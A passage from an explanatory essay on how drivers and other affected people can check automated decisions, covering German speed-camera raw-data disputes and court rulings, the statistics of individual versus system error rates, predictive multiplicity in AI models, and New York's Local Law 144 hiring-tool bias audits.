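With 100 readings F is 4.1, and with 400 it is 8.2. More readings improve the certified value but not the estimate, which still uses two. The PTB also simulated 10,000 passes at 50 km/h with 400 readings each. It calculated that the estimate would differ from the true speed by more than 3 km/h about once in 680 passes, while the certified value would stay well within that 3 km/h limit.

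The PTB then tested the argument on real traffic. It ran a laser scanner next to its reference installation on the A39 autobahn and compared 798 passes, all faster than 100 km/h, with the reference speed:

| | Certified value | Estimate from first and last readings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.12% | 0.52% |
| Average error | −0.17% | −1.74% |
| Distance from the average to the 3% limit | 23.6 standard deviations | 2.4 standard deviations |

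The PTB requires at least five standard deviations before it approves a camera, so a camera that worked like the estimate would not be approved. The certified speed is therefore the one to believe. If the certified speed is 130 km/h and the estimate is 127, the gap is no reason to doubt the certified speed.

However, the table also shows that the estimate was on average 1.74 percent too low on the autobahn, or about 2 km/h at 120 km/h. The formula does not predict this, since random scatter should make the estimate too high as often as too low. The offset makes it even more misleading to take the estimate at face value, because a driver's expert would tend to find a lower speed even when the camera was right. But if the offset were steady and the expert knew about it, the expert could correct for it. The limit would then be 3/0.52, or nearly six, standard deviations away, which is more than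 the five the PTB asks for.

That correction assumes the offset is the same at every site, which cannot be established from 798 passes on one autobahn. It does suggest that even two readings might expose a gross error in the camera's calculation, although they are a poor substitute for the certified value. The Saarland court similarly accepted that the certified value was more accurate, and wanted the raw data only to show that a particular reading could not be right.

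The PTB told the court that the newest TraffiStar software no longer stored the two time values, so nobody could calculate the estimate any more. If people were misusing the data, publishing the offset and the scatter would have been better than deleting the data.

### Would storing every reading only recheck the arithmetic?

The PTB says that storing all the readings instead of two would not really help drivers test the measurement. It argues that fitting a line through all the points would produce the certified speed again, which would show only that the manufacturer's programmers, the PTB's testers and the checker can all program the same simple formula. The PTB also told the Saarland court that the TraffiStar already compares up to 100 or more separate speed measurements for each car and produces a result only if they agree.

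Whether this is right depends on the fault. If a camera's clock makes every interval look 5 percent shorter than it was, the calculated speed will be about 5 percent too high, but all the readings will still lie on a straight line. Nobody could find this fault in the stored data, though a tester would find it at once by comparing the camera's measurement with a reference value.

Suppose a car approaches the camera at 50 km/h for half a second. Halfway through, the laser's reflection point shifts from one part of the car to another part 30 centimetres nearer. Engineers call this a step effect. The car seems to have covered an extra 30 centimetres, and the fitted line gives 53.2 km/h, just outside the permitted error. Repeating the calculation gives 53.2 again, as the PTB says it would. But anyone who plots the readings will see two parallel lines with a jump between them, and either half alone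 gives the correct 50 km/h.

The PTB answers that cameras discard such passes. Its paper *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* (2023) lists step effects among the normal reasons for discarding a measurement. The paper also argues that if anyone could use the extra data in the file to check a reading, the camera could do the same and reject bad readings itself. That is true only of checks the designers thought of. An expert with the full readings could see whether the camera's rule had worked in this case, or apply a rule discovered years after the approval. So the PTB's argument holds for faults like the slow clock but not for faults like the jump.

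### The Leivtec XV3

The PTB first approved the Leivtec XV3, a mobile camera that uses infrared pulses, in July 2009. During the type test, the PTB recorded many thousands of passing vehicles and found no reading outside the limits.

In October 2020 the PTB announced that it had received a report of possible errors with some current vehicles in very unusual situations. It had recreated the situation at its reference installation but could not reproduce the effect. The PTB's *Zwischenstand im Zusammenhang mit mutmaßlichen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2021) reports that outside experts had shown that the camera could make errors beyond its permitted limits, sometimes to the driver's disadvantage, and that the PTB eventually reproduced this in principle. In December 2020 it approved an amended manual that ruled out the known cases. Three months later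 it learned that a second group of experts, experimenting on step effects, had shown that errors could occur even when operators followed the new manual. The PTB then ran a large series of its own experiments, using cars with special reflectors inside, and recorded errors beyond the limits on 31 March 2021.

All the errors in that series favoured the driver. The PTB's *Abschlussstand im Zusammenhang mit unzulässigen Messwertabweichungen beim Geschwindigkeitsüberwachungsgerät Leivtec XV3* (2021) reports that the largest were 5.29 km/h too low for readings up to 100 km/h and 4.19 percent too low for higher readings. It doesn't give the size of the errors against drivers, but reports that they all occurred when the camera was on the left side of the road from the driver's viewpoint. The conditions were rare, and even with specially prepared cars, the PTB needed well over a thousand passes to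 find a combination of car, camera position and speed that sometimes produced an error.

According to a Bundestag paper, the PTB holds that an approved camera can never be off by more than the permitted error. But the PTB itself documented a counterexample, the Leivtec XV3. The experts staged their passes to provoke errors, so their results are weak evidence of how often errors occurred in ordinary traffic and don't establish that many drivers paid fines they did not owe.

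If 21,121 randomly chosen passes produce no error, as in the TraffiStar tests, the true error rate is below about 1 in 7,000 with 95 percent confidence (3 divided by 21,121). That figure applies only to conditions like those in the test. The Leivtec XV3 failed in a combination of conditions that its type test had not included, and a larger test under the original test conditions might also have missed the problem.

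Both sides can use this history. The outside experts found the fault by comparing the camera with independent measuring equipment, which is how the PTB says people must look for design faults, and not by studying one driver's file. But once they had found it, the stored data became valuable. In every faulty reading, the camera had measured the car over less than 12.2 metres, and its evaluation software displays the measuring distance among the supplementary data. In all the second group's faulty cases, the start photograph showed the number plate partly outside the measuring frame. A driver whose file shows a longer distance and a number plate fully inside the frame therefore has good reason to think that this fault did not affect the reading.

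In its 2023 paper, the PTB says it does not test supplementary data of this kind and cannot vouch for their reliability. Two years earlier, it had used such data to describe which readings were suspect.

### What the federal courts decided

The Bundesverfassungsgericht first dealt with data that authorities already hold, in a decision of November 2020 that the traffic lawyer Fromm (2021) summarises in *Scope of the right of access to the files*. Officials had accused a driver of exceeding a 120 km/h limit by 30 km/h, and the lower courts had refused to give him raw data, the camera's maintenance record and other material outside the court file. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that this violated his right to a fair trial. Drivers can demand such information if they ask in good time and specify what they want, and if it is connected to the offence and recognisably relevant to their defence.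 They do not need to show signs of a malfunction first, so they can use the data to look for one, provided the data exist.

The second decision, in June 2023, concerned data that the camera, a Leivtec XV3, had not stored. The driver from the 95 km/h example had lost his last ordinary appeal in May 2020, five months before the PTB's first announcement about the camera. An earlier version of the camera's software had stored many intermediate values, and he complained that an update had stopped this. The federal prosecutor general argued that engineers had no agreed definition of raw data, and that it was up to the legislature to choose among ways to document measurements better. The driver's lawyer proposed a definition in reply and added that, according to experts, raw data could have revealed the camera's fault sooner.

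The Bundesverfassungsgericht did not accept the complaint for decision. It reasoned that the driver wanted more than access to existing information. He wanted the state to use only cameras that create and keep a particular kind of evidence, and he had not adequately explained why the right to a fair trial should require that. The court also noted that experts disagreed about whether raw data were any use. It did not rule on whether a better argument could succeed.

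His own reading may well have been correct. The local court had found that both photographs showed his car within the measuring frame as the rules required, which makes the known fault less likely, but nobody could check the reading much further.

Small fines make it even harder to get an answer. Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen (2025) turned away a driver whom a local court had fined €70 on the basis of a TraffiStar reading, because he had not complained at the right stage that the court had denied him a hearing. For fines of up to €100 with no further penalty, the denial of a hearing is the only procedural complaint that can lead to an appeal.

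The Saarland ruling bound only courts in Saarland. For seven years a driver there could defeat a reading by objecting that the raw data were missing, while courts in neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate convicted drivers on the same kind of reading. In April 2025 the higher regional court in Saarbrücken asked the Bundesgerichtshof to resolve the conflict. In a press release, which the motoring club ACE reprinted in *Benzinpreis-Achterbahn*, the court said that the higher courts and constitutional courts of other states had all rejected the Saarland view and that, as far as it could tell, no camera then approved in Germany stored its raw data. Some cameras had stored raw data in the past, and Bundesgerichtshof (2023) concerned a driver's request for a day's stored raw data from a roadside sensor made by the company ESO.

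The Bundesgerichtshof had sent an earlier speeding referral back to the court in Zweibrücken without answering it (Bundesgerichtshof (2022)), but on 2 July 2026 it decided that courts may use a reading even if the camera did not store the raw data. AUTO BILD's *Blitzer-Hammer* told motorists that the missing-data argument no longer works in court, and the Saarbrücken court applied the decision in August.

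Burhoff (2026), a lawyer and former judge, reports in the blog series *OWi I* that the main reason is that there is no duty to create new evidence. Burhoff considers this irrelevant because courts may skip the detailed examination only if the driver can carry one out. If a manufacturer makes checking harder without any technical need, the shortcut is no longer fair. Burhoff's argument seems the better one where an update removed data that the camera used to store, as happened with the TraffiStar and the Leivtec XV3. It is weaker for a camera that never stored such data. Burhoff accepts that the question is settled in practice.

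Drivers still have the 2020 right to existing data, but courts interpret it narrowly. Burhoff reports that Thuringia's constitutional court ruled in August 2026 that drivers must ask for this data early and go to court promptly if the authority refuses. A month later, a local court in Landstuhl refused to make the authority supply, free of charge, the software for reading the files. In October 2026, according to Burhoff, the local court in Cologne denied a driver the other measurements the camera had made in the same session.

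The PTB supports refusals like the one in Cologne, and compares a camera's series of measurements to a day's sales at a filling station. One station's customers bought between 4 and 117 litres of diesel in a day, and none of those amounts shows whether the pump measured the next customer's fuel correctly. Releasing the whole series would also expose other drivers' faces and number plates. The comparison fits the Leivtec XV3's faults well, because an error of 5 km/h would look like any other speed in the series. But Schütze told the Saarland court that raw data could show whether a camera had discarded an unusual number of measurements. The PTB replies that even if a camera discarded 99 percent of passes, there could be no doubt about the other 1 percent. That follows only if the camera's rules catch every bad reading, and the Leivtec XV3's rules did not.

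### Why the voting machines lost and the cameras won

The PTB had also tested the Nedap voting machines, and in 2009 the Bundesverfassungsgericht held that those tests could not replace checks by citizens. The Saarland court relied on that judgment, though it conceded that the judgment rested mainly on the principle that elections must be public. But the judgment also drew on the rule of law, which requires that people can see and check how the state uses its power, and the Saarland court thought this applied equally to a speeding fine.

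The outcomes differ mostly because the legal bases differ. Citizens themselves are supposed to oversee an election count, while in a speeding case the constitution guarantees a fair trial. The Bundesverfassungsgericht judges fairness by the procedure as a whole, including the need for courts to work efficiently, and it allows simpler procedures for minor offences. The PTB's tests can therefore count towards the fairness of the trial.

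The stakes also differ, though less than they seem to. A miscount could give seats in parliament to the wrong party, and the Nedap machines kept no independent record that could be used to correct it. A wrong speed reading usually costs one person a modest fine, and the deduction absorbs small errors, whereas an election has no equivalent margin. But the court was concerned in 2009 that one faulty program could affect every machine that ran it, and a design fault in a camera can likewise affect every driver measured in the conditions that trigger it. Some drivers also lose their licence, and their job as a result.

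The complainants also wanted different remedies. In 2009 the court struck down the rules for voting computers but let the election result stand, whereas the drivers wanted courts to throw out readings already taken. A middle course would have been to require new cameras to store raw data while letting old readings stand, which is close to what the court did in 2009. The Saarland court went further and made the readings unusable, while the Bundesgerichtshof refused to exclude them.

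### An experiment on the raw data

An experiment could test the technical part of the dispute. Engineers could set up cameras beside the PTB's reference installation and have them store every reading, both from ordinary traffic and from staged passes like those that caused the Leivtec XV3 to measure speeds incorrectly. Outside experts would then get the stored readings, without the reference speeds, and mark the passes where they thought the certified speed was outside the permitted error limits.

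Suppose that 100 of 2,000 passes have a faulty certified speed. If the experts mark 80 of those 100 and only 10 of the 1,900 sound ones, the raw data clearly contain evidence that is missing from the certified value. If they mark 5 of the faulty passes and 95 of the sound ones, they have marked 5 percent of each group, which is no better than guessing. If the PTB is right, the result should be close to the second. Priester and Schütze should expect the first, at least for gross errors. The Leivtec XV3 would be a good camera to test first, because its fault is known and the claim that raw data would have exposed it sooner is still untested.

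The Saarland court had to choose between the experts without such an experiment, and its ruling depended on the choice. It said missing raw data would not restrict the defence if the data were completely unsuitable for checking a reading. A result close to guessing would therefore undermine the ruling by the court's own reasoning. A good result would not reopen the question the Bundesgerichtshof has decided, but it would give lawmakers a strong reason to require new cameras to store raw data. The Saarland court found that storing the data would take little technical effort.

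## What a system's error rate says about one person's case

A driver can accept that a certified camera is almost never wrong and still insist that it was wrong about her, because its error rate describes thousands of passes and her fine depends on only one. Courts and agencies often use that rate to answer individual challenges, and metrologists have worked out how far that is justified.

### A reading of 103

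OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), better known as JCGM 106, is the standard guide. It uses "specific risk" for the risk of a wrong verdict on one item that has already been measured, and "global risk" for the risk of a wrong verdict on an item drawn at random and not yet measured.

Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h and a camera reads 103. The camera's standard uncertainty is 2 km/h, which is the standard deviation of the speeds the car might really have been doing. The limit is then 1.5 standard deviations below the reading. If errors follow a normal distribution and the court knows nothing else about the car's speed, the chance that the driver was within the limit is:

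Φ((100 − 103) / 2) = Φ(−1.5) ≈ 6.7 percent

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from its mean.

A low average error rate does not reduce that figure. On a road where nearly everyone drives at 80 or 130, the camera would rarely place a driver on the wrong side of the limit, so its global risk would be tiny. A driver measured at 103 would still have a 6.7 percent chance of being innocent, as long as speeds just above and just below the limit were about equally common.

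But knowing how fast other people drive can raise or lower the figure. OIML's method combines the reading with what the assessor already knew. Suppose speeds on the road are normally distributed around an average of 90, with a standard deviation of 5. Many more drivers then travel at 98 than at 105, so a reading of 103 is more likely to be too high, and the chance that the driver was within the limit rises to about 26 percent. If the average speed is 110, the chance falls below 2 percent. Two drivers with the same reading from the same kind of camera can therefore have very different chances of being innocent if other drivers on their roads travel at different speeds.

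### What a safety margin costs

The usual protection is a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which officials act. In OIML's example, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2 percent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If they want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should act only on readings of about 107 or more. German authorities get a similar effect by subtracting the permitted error from the reading, so a reading of 103 would not lead to a fine.

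The margin has a price. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 drivers on the slower road above, where 2,275 are really over the limit:

| Police act on readings above | Drivers caught | Caught but within the limit | Speeders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 3,166 | 1,437 | 546 |
| 103 km/h | 789 | 87 | 1,573 |
| 106 km/h | 148 | 1 | 2,128 |

With no margin, the camera classifies 98 percent of all drivers correctly, yet 45 percent of the drivers it catches were not speeding. A margin of 6 km/h almost eliminates wrongful fines but lets about 94 percent of speeders go. With a given instrument, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other, and OIML treats the balance between them as a business or policy decision. Reducing both at once requires a more precise instrument, and approved cameras are much more precise than this one.

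A margin can also protect the other side. OIML describes a factory that makes precision resistors, 90 in every 100 of which meet the specification. To protect its customers, the factory rejects any resistor that measures close to the permitted limits. It ships 84 of the 100, and 99 percent of those are good, but 7 of the 16 it rejects are good too. The inspection is right about 92 resistors in 100, but you can't tell from that figure that nearly half the rejections are mistakes.

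A benefits agency that sets its fraud threshold to protect the budget is in the same position as the factory. Almost all the payments it approves may be correct while a large share of its refusals are wrong. But unlike the factory, which loses a little money on each good resistor it throws away, the agency passes the cost of a wrong refusal to the claimant. Anyone who gives a refused claimant an accuracy figure should at least include the figure for refusals.

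### No errors in 300 files

A benefits agency has no manufacturer's figure for the uncertainty of its decisions, so it has to estimate its error rate from a sample. Suppose auditors draw 300 claims at random, decide each one again, and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The auditors can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In an agency with 100,000 claims, there could still be as many as about 1,000 wrong decisions.

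The auditors have confirmed that the 300 decisions they checked were correct, but not that any other particular decision was. Suppose the software miscalculates every claim from people with two part-time jobs, and there are 500 such claims. A sample of 300 would include none of these claims about 22 percent of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). The auditors would then correctly report an error rate below 1 percent, even though a claimant with two part-time jobs would be certain to get a wrong decision.

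An audit like this is a fair reason to assume at first that a decision is right. But the 1 percent error rate applies to a claim drawn at random, so it gives little reason to keep assuming this once the claimant points to something unusual about her case.

Election auditors can do more with a sample because all the voters share one outcome. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, describe the first four risk-limiting audits, which three counties carried out in 2008. They point out that people and scanners will almost always read a few hand-marked ballots differently. An audit that required a full recount after every discrepancy would be useless, so a risk-limiting audit tests whether the errors could have changed the winner.

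That approach doesn't work for benefits. A scanner's mistakes in favour of one candidate can cancel out its mistakes in favour of the other, but overpaying one claimant doesn't compensate another who was underpaid. The agency also can't afford the equivalent of a full hand count, because it would have to decide all 100,000 claims again, and it bought the software to avoid that work.

### Predictions with no right answer to check

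Speeds and benefit claims have a reference value, even if it is hard to find. Many AI systems make predictions about people, and a prediction may have no reference value.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of software that estimates whether a psychiatric patient will become violent. A typical output is a 26 percent chance of a violent act in the next several months. Whether or not the patient attacks someone, the outcome doesn't show that the score was wrong, because events with a 26 percent chance happen fairly often but usually don't. An assessor can check that such scores are calibrated across many patients, but nobody can check one patient's score alone.

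It isn't clear that a person has a risk of his own. Suppose that 30 percent of people with a certain criminal record reoffend within two years. Among those who also have a steady job, the figure is 15 percent, and among those who live in a particular district, it is 40 percent. A man who belongs to all three groups could get any of these scores, and each would be accurate for its group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* discusses it through the example of a patient whose doctor mentions a 10 percent chance of a stroke, and agrees with Alan Hájek that it affects every interpretation of probability.

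Dawid also tries starting from the individual, assuming that each person has a risk and working out what that implies for groups. This approach leads to essentially one value per person, but the value depends on what information the assessor has, and usually nobody can compute it. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains a deeply problematic concept, though people can use it in practice if they are careful.

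A person who gets a score of 30 percent therefore can't prove that it should have been 20 if the information behind it is complete and correct. If the record is false or leaves out her job, she can prove that, and the score should then change because the information has changed. She can also object to the threshold, or to being judged on her district at all.

Waiting to see what happens often doesn't show whether a decision was right. A refused borrower has no loan to repay, and a defendant in jail can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. For some decisions, no later outcome would settle the question. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* about selective college admissions, where officers weigh many goals and no decision is objectively correct.

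### When an equally accurate model disagrees

Researchers can still compare models with each other. Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person.

Suppose a lender has two models that predict whether borrowers will repay. Each is right for 800 of 1,000 borrowers, but they disagree on 170. Because each prediction is yes or no, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. The models have the same total, so each must be right for 85 of the 170. Both are right for 715 of the other 830, or 86 percent. The lender can truthfully call either model 80 percent accurate, but for the 170 people on whom the models disagree, it is no better on average than a coin toss.

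Disagreement on this scale is realistic. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) used data on American defendants to study models that predict arrests. It found that a competing model with an error rate within 1 percent of the original's reversed the prediction for 17 percent of people. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues compared over two million simple decision trees using data from COMPAS, the risk-scoring program in the Loomis case. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical images. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

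| Data | What researchers compared | Cases with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests of defendants | Linear models close to the best one | 44% |
| COMPAS data | Over 2 million decision trees | 52% |
| Blood cell images, most stable networks | 50 networks with different random starts | 1.2% |
| Breast ultrasound images, least stable networks | 50 networks with different random starts | 50% |
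| College applications | Two models, one trained on an extra year of data | 73% (different score out of 10) |

The larger percentages need some care. The 52 percent includes anyone about whom even one of two million trees dissented, and a person who searches that many models for one that favours her has a good chance of finding it. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose a *conflict ratio* for each person, which is the share of models on the losing side:

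conflict ratio = min(models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

If 495 of 500 models refuse one applicant, her ratio is 0.01. If 260 refuse another, his ratio is 0.48. Both count as conflicting cases, but only he has a strong reason to call the refusal arbitrary.

"Equally accurate" is also a loose term. In another experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues predicted whether people had jobs. Their best model was right 77.6 percent of the time, and they counted any model within 10 percentage points of that as comparable. A lender could fairly object to a comparison with a model it would never have used. In the ultrasound study, some networks differed in accuracy by up to 16 percent, but with only 156 test images, Lockfisch and colleagues could not show statistically that one was better than another. Some of the apparent ties may therefore be real differences that the test was too small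 to detect.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that competing models can give the same person substantially different risk scores in medicine, lending and criminal justice. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), these differences are especially large near the decision threshold and disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

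### What a person can do with a flipped result

The same 2026 paper recounts the argument that predictive multiplicity creates a "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a borrower and an equally accurate one would approve her, she may have grounds to question the decision, but she has not shown that it was a mistake. The second model may be wrong about her, and a lender that approved everyone whom any equally accurate model would approve would lend to many people who can't repay. She has shown that the model gave the lender little reason to refuse her, which is a good argument for a review by someone with information the models lacked.

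Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations calculate the conflict ratio for everyone they decide about, and not rely on automation alone when the ratio is high. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter rule, under which a group of networks answers only if all its members agree. This generally made the answers more accurate and more stable, but left more cases for human experts.

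Both approaches fail when all the models make the same mistake. On the X-ray images, Lockfisch and colleagues found cases that every network got wrong, and the rule would never send those to a doctor. A claimant with a stranger's earnings in her file has the same problem, because every model would start from the same false figure. Models can also agree for no good reason. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues gave half the points labels that were impossible to predict. Models trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed about those points, and disagreement appeared only when the training data varied. Retraining on about 200 random resamples was enough to reveal most of the disagreement.

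Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the EU AI Act already lends some support to checking individuals, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could probably comply with figures for groups. They accept that checking every individual goes beyond what the Act requires of organisations that use these systems.

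### Human decisions vary too

Defenders of automated decisions reply that a person's result also depends on which official gets the file, and the evidence for this is strong. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. Few of the models in these experiments produce results that differ that much. Differences in officials' decisions can also reflect racial bias. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges departed from a recommended default to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

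Having a person make the final decision might still keep a model's arbitrariness from affecting the applicant. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in 2022. Two models scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, applicants whose officers saw the higher score were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference that chance could easily explain.

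This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so a lucky score might have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically ruled anyone out. A caseworker with five minutes and little information besides the score might follow it much more closely. The experiment also did not measure how often two officers would have disagreed about the same application.

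The reply defeats the idea that human decisions are better because they are consistent, but it is less convincing as a defence of ignoring predictive multiplicity. An agency can retrain a model 200 times to find out which cases are unstable, but it can't have 200 judges hear the same case, so it has less excuse for not knowing where a model is unstable. A single model's arbitrary errors can also affect more decisions. If every lender buys the same model, a borrower it happens to score badly will be refused everywhere, whereas different loan officers would probably have made different mistakes.

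### A margin of error for each prediction

A speed reading comes with a stated uncertainty, and metrologists want AI outputs to have one too. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a classifier report a probability for every possible answer. A heart monitor might report an 85 percent chance of an irregular rhythm and a 15 percent chance of a normal one, instead of just "irregular".

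The method for speed cameras does not transfer directly, because a camera's verdict compares a measurement with a fixed limit, while a classifier learns its rule from data. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty. For a credit model, they would be:

- errors in the records used for training
- borrowers whose recorded facts were the same but who turned out differently
- the choice of one type of model over another
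- the values that training gave the model's parameters
- errors in the new applicant's own data

Covering all five sources of uncertainty is difficult. One of their demonstrations, which classifies land from satellite data, explicitly models four. The other uses a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats and does not separate the sources. Adel and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the model itself is often larger in machine learning than in models based on physics. Allowing for imprecise inputs also would not normally reveal that an earnings figure belongs to someone else.

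Conformal prediction, another common method, offers a firmer guarantee. The system can output "will repay", "will not repay" or "either". The developer uses past cases with known outcomes to adjust how often it outputs "either", so that the output includes the true outcome for at least 95 percent of new applicants. The guarantee holds for almost any model, provided that the new applicants resemble the past cases.

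But the 95 percent is again an average. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 applicants are employees and 1,000 are self-employed, and the replies include the true outcome for 97 percent of the employees but only 77 percent of the self-employed. The overall figure is still 95 percent, and it would mislead a self-employed applicant who relied on it. The developer can set a separate guarantee for the self-employed, but some smaller group within them may still do worse. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

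These methods can still help decide which cases need a person's attention, much like a guard band. Suppose an agency stops a payment when a claimant's fraud score is above 30 percent. It retrains the model 200 times, and one claimant's scores range from 24 to 37 percent. The agency could send her file to a caseworker and stop payments automatically only when all 200 scores are above 30. Caseworkers would have more files to read, and some fraudulent claimants would be paid for longer, but no one would automatically lose a benefit because of which of the 200 versions the agency installed.

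## Whether audits and certificates of AI find the faults that matter

An agency can retrain its model to find out which of its decisions are unstable, but the people it refuses usually can't make it do so. A mandatory audit is one way to force an organisation to look for faults. New York City was the first place to require one for commercial hiring software. Employers have to publish the results, so outsiders can check the audits.

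### What New York's bias audit measures

The city's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions, if the software replaces human judgement or contributes substantially to it. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

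The main figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, it is:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. By Kun's account, accountability requires a sanction, and a low ratio leads to a sanction only if somebody brings a case under another law.

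Many hiring tools give each candidate a score. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023) argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

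The city's rules also leave the auditor a lot to decide. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, how to interpret the evidence, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

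The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how they describe their hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. It also prevents anyone from finding out whether the law has reduced discrimination.

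Employers may have published mainly the favourable audits. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), and some auditors told them that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit could save an employer money, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students started searching, though the researchers could not establish why.

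Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is roughly consistent with the earlier finding of 9 low ratios in 386. Wright and colleagues' reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

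A larger problem is that 83 percent of the audits lacked some applicants' race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns every missing person to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, which the employer should know.

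### Who checked the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75 percent of which never reached the department.

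Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it benefits from stricter enforcement. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring because it relied on complaints and received few.

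### What the audit leaves out for a rejected applicant

If an audit reports a ratio of 0.95 for a rejected applicant's group, she learns that the tool selected people like her about as often as others, but not whether it read her CV correctly or whether its score is relevant to the job. She may also belong to a group that the audit doesn't cover. A Local Law 144 audit, for example, doesn't have to examine age, yet in 2023 the federal employment regulator settled its first case over a hiring algorithm against iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected older applicants.

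The law gives her little help in challenging the result. She can't sue under it, and the employer doesn't have to offer her a human assessment unless another law requires one. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) separates rules that make AI visible to the state from rules that let an affected person challenge a decision. It suggests asking of any such rule where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the harm. In New York she could complain to a department that most test callers failed to reach. The department could fine the employer for a missing audit but could not reopen her application.

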